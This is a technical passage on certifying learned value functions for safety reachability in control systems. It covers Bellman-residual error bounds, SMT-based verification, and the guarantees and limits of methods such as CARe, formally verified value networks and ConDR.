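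Smoothness helps rule out large spikes in the residual. In six dimensions, a mean below 7 × 10⁻⁷ excludes a peak of 1, and a well-trained network might achieve that mean. Excluding a peak of 0.1 requires a mean below 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. But small residuals can also cause a sign error. On the countdown chain without a discount, residuals of about 0.02 along a single path of 50 steps are enough to hide the failure. In six dimensions, a narrow tube around such a path has almost no volume, so these residuals barely affect the mean.

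A better training method cannot avoid the general difficulty. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) work out how many samples any algorithm needs to guarantee accuracy at every input when the function to be learned is itself a standard neural network, and find that the number is too large to be practical. A useful limit on the peak requires knowing more about the function than its values at sampled points.

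### What an average does guarantee

An average value error limits how many states have the wrong sign, although not which ones. Suppose V̂ and V₁ disagree about whether a state is safe, and pick any η above zero. Either |V₁| is at most η at that state, or V̂ is off by more than η, because it lies on the other side of zero. The share of states with an error above η is at most the mean error divided by η. Hence

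share of misclassified states ≤ share with |V₁| ≤ η + (mean of |V̂ − V₁|)/η

If the true values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first term of the bound is η. For a mean error m, the bound is smallest at η = √m, where it equals 2√m. A mean error of 0.0025 therefore allows up to 10% of states to have the wrong sign, and lowering the bound to 1% requires a mean error of 0.000025.

The first term depends on the system, not the network, so it may be impossible to make small. Many systems have large regions where the best achievable margin is barely positive. The sign-preserving discount from the section on the discount factor is an extreme case because its exact value is zero at every safe state. With that value in place of V₁, the first term is at least the share of safe states for any η.

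The second term requires the mean value error, which a training run does not measure. Inferring it from the mean residual involves the factor 1/(1−γ), the concentrability coefficients and the discount bias. Mean value error is also only a rough guide to misclassification. The humanoid critics had similar mean value errors but very different miss rates.

A controller can often reach misclassified states even if they are a small share of all states. A greedy controller picks the action with the highest value, which favours states that the critic overrates. Suppose each action has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a doomed state that the critic values highly. If the controller compares five actions at each of 200 steps, the chance that at least one of these 1,000 options leads to such a state is 63%, and the controller will tend to choose it. Pessimistic errors have less effect, because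 the controller usually has another option.

Misclassified states can also be rare but widely scattered. Haoran Li and colleagues construct a problem in which a critic with an arbitrarily small L^p value error, for any finite p, picks the wrong action in only a tiny share of states, but almost every state is near one of them. If a disturbed sensor reported that nearby state instead of the true one, the controller would choose the wrong action. In two dimensions, for example, discs of wrong values with radius 0.0001 could be centred on every point of a grid with spacing 0.01. They would cover 0.03% of the area, but no state would be more than about 0.007 from the centre of one. A sup-norm bound on the value error rules out wrong choices wherever the correct action is better than the others by more than twice the bound.

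A lower average error does not even guarantee better decisions. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (2025) describes a backgammon program whose estimated value error fell by half during training while its play kept getting worse. Choosing a move depends on the differences in value between the positions that can follow, and the estimates of these differences can become less accurate even as the average error in the values falls.

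The states at the boundary of the safe set matter most for a backup policy, because that is where it has to take over. Suppose the state space is a unit square, the boundary is a straight line across it parallel to a side, and the critic misclassifies unsafe states as safe in a strip 0.01 wide along 5% of that line. The strip covers 0.05% of the square, so the critic would be 99.95% accurate on random states. But if the system is equally likely to reach the boundary at any point, the backup policy will start too late in one approach out of 20.

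## From a value error bound to a certified set of states

An average value error limits how many states a critic misclassifies. A uniform bound also identifies the states where a mistake is possible. If V̂ is within η of the true value at every state in a region, each state falls into one of three groups:

V̂(s) ≥ η: certainly safe

V̂(s) < −η: certainly unsafe

−η ≤ V̂(s) < η: undecided

The true value of an undecided state lies between −2η and 2η, so a state whose true value is outside that range always gets a definite answer. If V̂ changes by g per metre where it crosses zero, the undecided band is about 2η/g metres wide. With η = 0.1, the band is about 20 centimetres wide at a slope of 1 and 4 metres wide at a slope of 0.05. Multiplying the margin function by a constant does not narrow the band, because it multiplies η and the slope by the same factor.

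The discounted Bellman residual bounds the error of V̂ relative to V_γ, but safety depends on V₁. Since V₁ is never above V_γ, a state with V̂(s) < −η is still certainly unsafe. To certify a state as safe, we must add an allowance b for the largest discount bias, so the condition becomes V̂(s) ≥ η + b.

The countdown chain shows why the allowance is needed. Let γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, and suppose V̂ equals V_γ. States up to 59 steps before failure are certainly unsafe, and states 60 to 79 steps before failure are undecided. Without the allowance, every state 80 or more steps before failure would count as certainly safe, although all of them eventually fail. On a chain of unlimited length, b is 2, which no value in this example can reach, so the corrected rule certifies nothing as safe.

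A useful b requires a limit on how late the worst margin can come. In the earlier example with a limit of 100 steps, a residual of 0.0001 and γ = 0.9993, states with V̂ of at least 0.145 are safe and states with V̂ below −0.143 are unsafe. (The safe threshold uses the direct limit on optimistic errors, which is tighter than η + b.)

### Proving a residual bound at every state

Testing the residual at sampled states gives only a lower estimate of ε. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can prove an upper bound. It takes a logical formula over real numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The engineer writes the trained network as an explicit formula and asks for a state in the region where the residual's absolute value exceeds ε. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the bound holds at every state in the region.

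Solvers can do this because they bound a formula over a whole box of states at once. Suppose the residual is x² − x for x between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that its absolute value never exceeds 0.3. On an interval from a to a + w, x² is at least a² and x is at most a + w, so the residual is at least a² − a − w, which is never below −0.25 − w. Twenty intervals of width 0.05 are therefore enough to prove the lower limit, and they also prove the upper one. Proving a limit of 0.26 takes 100 intervals, because the true maximum is 0.25 and the margin is only 0.01. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with dimension, so dividing each of six axes into twenty pieces makes 64 million boxes.

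*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver dReal, which handles sines and exponentials as well as polynomials. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly, so dReal allows a small tolerance δ when it reports a solution. A reported counterexample may therefore be spurious, but an "unsatisfiable" result holds for the exact formula. The proof covers only the formula as written, so dReal will not detect a modelling error such as the wrong mass for a drone.

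### CARe: a finite horizon without a discount

CARe learns a value V̂(t,x) for a system that runs until a fixed time T. Write V for the true value, the best achievable worst margin between t and T. It satisfies a differential equation in place of the Bellman equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(T,x) = ℓ(x)

Here H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V by moving the state, against the worst disturbance. Suppose V̂ differs from ℓ by at most ε₁ at time T, and the left-hand side of the equation is at most ε₂ in size for V̂ at every earlier time. Then

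|V̂(t,x) − V(t,x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T−t)

To see this, let U = V + ε₁ + ε₂(T−t). The added terms do not depend on x, so H is unchanged and the left-hand side for U is −ε₂. For V̂ it is at least −ε₂. Since U ≥ V̂ at time T, the comparison principle, a standard result, gives V̂ ≤ U at all earlier times. The lower bound follows the same way.

One step of the proof in *CARe*, that V̂ lies below an auxiliary value function, is false. For a system that never moves, the auxiliary function equals ℓ, but V̂ = ℓ + ε₂(T−t) meets both conditions and lies above ℓ. The error bound is still correct, because the direct argument proves it without that step.

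The allowed error grows with the horizon, although the bound has no factor 1/(1−γ). A residual of 0.23 per second allows an error of up to 0.23 after one second and almost 14 after a minute.

The guarantee depends on the largest residual, so the training loss is the mean residual plus a fraction of the largest residual in the batch. That fraction is 10% while training extends the horizon backwards from T, and 30% during fine-tuning. The solver then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the program fine-tunes the network with 10% of the samples drawn near that point. If it finds none, the program lowers the target error by 10%. In either case, the program then repeats the search.

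Solanki and colleagues ran this loop on a system with two state variables, in which the controller sets an object's acceleration. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the horizon was one second.

| Round | Error to certify | Training time | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 2 | 0.270 | none | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
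| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 5 | 0.219 | none | 237 s | Counterexample |

After the fifth round, fine-tuning could not bring the loss below the new target, so 0.243 was the final result. The solver ran for about two and three-quarter hours in total. It found counterexamples quickly, but each successful proof took about twice as long as the one before, which fits the shrinking slack.

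The task was to find the states that the object can reach from a disc where x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, with x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 as the margin function. At the edge of the disc this function has a slope of 1.41. If the learned value is about as steep at the edge of the reachable set, an error of 0.243 leaves an undecided band 0.34 wide, about half the radius of the disc. (A figure caption gives the radius as 0.25. In that case the true value would never fall below −0.0625, and an accurate network could not certify any state as reachable.)

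### A value learned by reinforcement learning

In *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, Solanki and colleagues apply the same solver to a discounted value with no final time. This value is the discounted total of a running cost h, which is negative inside a target set and zero outside it. The controller minimises this total, so a negative value means it can reach the target.

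They offer two routes to a value error bound. The operator route certifies a bound on the Bellman residual and multiplies it by 1/(1−γ), as in the general bound. With their time step of 0.05 seconds and κ = 1 per second, the factor is 20.5, so certifying a value error of 0.1 requires a residual below 0.0049. The solver must also account for the motion during each step and the best control for that step.

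The other route certifies the residual of the differential equation that the true value W satisfies:

κW = h + min over controls of (rate of change of W)

Adding a constant c to a learned value Ŵ does not affect its rate of change but raises its residual by κc. If the residual is at most ε in magnitude everywhere, lowering Ŵ by ε/κ makes the residual zero or negative everywhere, and the comparison principle implies that the lowered function is below W. Similarly, raising Ŵ by ε/κ places it above W. The value error is therefore at most ε/κ, which equals the residual bound ε when κ = 1.

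This argument depends on the discount. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations (2026)* gives an undiscounted example in which a state decays towards zero and the residual never exceeds δ. The residual shrinks roughly as 1/t along the path, so its total is infinite however small δ is. The paper therefore bounds the residual relative to the running cost. A neural network could hardly meet that condition here, because the running cost is zero everywhere outside the target and the residual would have to be exactly zero there too.

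Solanki and colleagues used the second route for their worked example, the object in a box from −2.5 to 2.5, with a target of radius 0.5 around the origin. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons. dReal returned "unsatisfiable" when checking for violations of a residual limit of 0.1, which certified that limit on the whole box. The limit is about ten times the 0.01 difference between the network and their numerical solution. They chose 0.1 to be deliberately conservative and expect that longer training or a richer network would allow a smaller limit.

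### An outer set that contains everything

From a value error of at most η, Solanki and colleagues derive an inner and an outer set:

{Ŵ < −η} ⊆ {states that can reach the target} ⊆ {Ŵ ≤ η}

Both inclusions follow from the value error bound, but the outer one is uninformative because the outer set is the whole region. The cost h is never positive, so W is never positive either, and a network within η of W never exceeds η. A smaller η does not help, because a state that cannot reach the target has a true value of exactly zero, and any positive error bound leaves zero indistinguishable from a slightly negative value.

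In the example, the controller can eventually bring the object to the target from any state if the object is allowed to leave the box on the way. In that case the whole region is the correct set, but the certificate would have produced the same set for any system.

The inner set is informative, but it covers only states from which the object can reach the target quickly. The cost is never below −0.5, so if the object needs at least t seconds to enter the target, W is at least −0.5e^(−t). An object at rest 2.5 from the origin needs at least two seconds, so W is at least −0.068. If the network's output is within 0.01 of W, it is above −0.1, and the state stays undecided even though the object can reach the target.

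The consequences are worse when the target is a failure set. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki and colleagues explain that having the controller maximise the same value gives the avoidance problem. As with the sign-preserving discount of El-Hajj and colleagues, safe states then have value zero and doomed states have negative values. The certificate can prove that some states are doomed, but it can never prove that a state is safe, and a safety filter needs proof of safety.

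A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. Suppose failure is permanent and incurs a penalty of 1 per second. With κ = 1, a state where failure within t seconds is unavoidable has a value of −e^(−t) or lower. If Ŵ is above −e^(−t) + η, the controller can therefore avoid failure for at least t seconds. With η = 0.1, this test certifies every permanently safe state for any time shorter than 1.6 seconds, even with the least favourable network.

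### Paths that leave the region

Like the Bellman residual bound, the comparison principle requires a condition at the edge of the region. Solanki and colleagues apply it on a bounded region but compare the learned and true values only at the initial time.

A zero residual throughout a region does not guarantee a zero value error there if the system can leave the region. Suppose x increases by 1 per second whatever the controller does, and the certified region runs from 0 to 1. The cost is zero up to x = 1, falls steadily to −1 at x = 2 and stays there. The function Ŵ = 0 satisfies the differential equation exactly throughout the region, so the theorem would give a value error of zero. But with κ = 1, the true value is −0.23 at x = 0 and −0.63 at x = 1. The system reaches the target after leaving the region, and the residual inside the region does not depend on the cost outside it.

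In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki and colleagues handle a bounded region by extending the equations of motion beyond it. This makes the true value well defined but does not constrain the network outside the region.

The discount limits how far the problem spreads. Integrating the residual along a path that stays inside for t seconds gives

value error at the start ≤ (ε/κ)(1 − e^(−κt)) + e^(−κt) × (value error at the edge)

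The relevant path for an optimistic or pessimistic error is the best one for either W or Ŵ. In the certified example, the true value lies between −0.5 and 0. If the program also clips the network to that range, the error at the edge is at most 0.5. The error is then at most 0.12 for a state whose path stays inside for three seconds, close to the certified 0.1, and at most 0.25 if the path leaves after one second. At position 2.5 with outward velocity, the certificate gives no tighter limit than the clipping does.

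CARe also certifies the residual only on a bounded region. With a finite horizon, if the state moves at a speed of at most v, nothing farther away than v(T−t) can affect its value, so the bound still holds at every state at least that far from the region's edge. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) uses the same fact to let a network ignore distant obstacles. It caps the margin at a constant, which leaves the safe set unchanged, and proves that obstacles farther away than the distance the state can travel plus that constant cannot change the value.

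### Why a better network may not lower the certified error

The differential-equation route has another limit that the operator route lacks. For a vehicle that moves at speed 1 on a line between −1 and 1, the shortest time to leave from x is W(x) = 1 − |x|, which has a kink in the middle where the best direction switches. Away from the kink, W satisfies the differential equation |W′(x)| = 1. Any smooth function that is zero at both ends has zero slope somewhere between them, and its residual there is 1. So no smooth network with the right values at the ends can have a residual below 1 everywhere, even if its values are within 0.001 of the truth.

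The Bellman residual does not have this problem, because it is at most 1 + γ times the largest value error. The operator route may therefore be the only way to certify a small error for systems whose best action switches abruptly, despite the factor 1/(1−γ).

### Certifying safety without the value error

A certificate of safety does not require V̂ to be close to V₁. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, instead verify two conditions for a fixed policy:

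V̂(s) ≥ 0 implies ℓ(s) ≥ 0

V̂(s) ≥ 0 implies V̂(next state) ≥ 0

If both conditions hold everywhere, a system that starts with V̂ ≥ 0 keeps V̂ ≥ 0 and never fails. Yang and colleagues chose these conditions because they consider exact verification of the Bellman equation "almost impossible" for a neural network.

Discount bias needs no separate allowance here. On the countdown chain at γ = 0.99, V_γ violates the second condition at exactly one state, 69 steps before failure, where its value is barely positive and the next value is negative. A solver that covers every state will find this violation. The certificate applies only to states inside the set. A state outside may be safe or bound to fail, and there is no limit on how much of the true safe set the certified set omits.

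Missing states are a problem in practice because training on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, sometimes until nothing is left. Yang and colleagues counteract this by raising V̂ at non-failure states that enter the set in one step. They obtained verified sets for all nine test tasks, which had two to six state variables. Their solver requires piecewise linear functions, so they used piecewise linear networks. For a robot dog, the proof applies to a network they fitted to the robot's motion. Verifying even a fairly small value network in four dimensions could take more than two hours.

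Two other methods are designed to reduce the computation needed for verification. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact formula with linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its slopes. The method computes these bounds on small pieces of the state space and subdivides the pieces where the bounds are too loose. It can verify larger networks than SMT solvers can. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) uses no neural network. It bounds the true value on grid cells and refines only the cells that remain undecided.

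### Beyond six dimensions

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work in higher dimensions, uses the finite-horizon equation of CARe but trains the network to err on the safe side by penalising optimistic residuals more heavily than pessimistic ones. Its V̂ is the margin ℓ minus a positive amount in proportion to the time remaining, so V̂ never exceeds ℓ and is exact at the final time, whatever the weights. If the optimistic residual is at most δ everywhere, V̂ exceeds the true value by at most δT, so every state with V̂ above δT is safe.

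For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, Givens and colleagues estimated the residual bound δ from 200,000 random samples. With 99.9% confidence, the residual stays below 0.158 on 99% of the region. They do not call the result a formal certificate, because the theorem requires the bound to hold on the whole region and the residual may be arbitrarily large on the remaining 1%.

| Work | State variables | Guarantee | Where the check holds |
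|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues, *CARe* | 2 | Value error at most 0.243 | Every state, but edge effects remain |
| Solanki and colleagues, February 2026 | 2 | Value error at most 0.1 | Every state, but edge effects remain |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 to 6 | The system never leaves the safe set | Every state |
| Givens and colleagues | 3 to 13 | Limit on the optimistic residual | 99% of states |

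The one-sided training made the quadrotor safer. Without a filter, 8.5% of test flights ended in a collision, compared with 8.1% with a filter trained on a symmetric loss and 5.2% with ConDR. Some flights may have started in states where a collision was unavoidable, but we can't tell how many because nobody knows the true safe set in 13 dimensions.

A pursuit game with six state variables allows a stricter test because its true values are known from a three-dimensional grid solution. ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe. Yet when Givens and colleagues started the game from states known to be safe, 7.8% of the runs against a learned pursuer ended in a collision. The filter also uses the slope of V̂ to choose its evasive action, and that slope can point the wrong way even where V̂ has the right sign.

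Jang and Xiao train a network to satisfy a similar inequality, but only where V̂ is at least zero. Their network outputs the maximum of several smooth functions, so it can form some of the kinks that a single smooth function cannot. The maximum satisfies the inequality if each function does, but the average may not. In tests on a quadrotor with ten state variables, their method led to markedly fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with. They use the safety theorem's conditions as a training target and do not claim that the trained network satisfies them.
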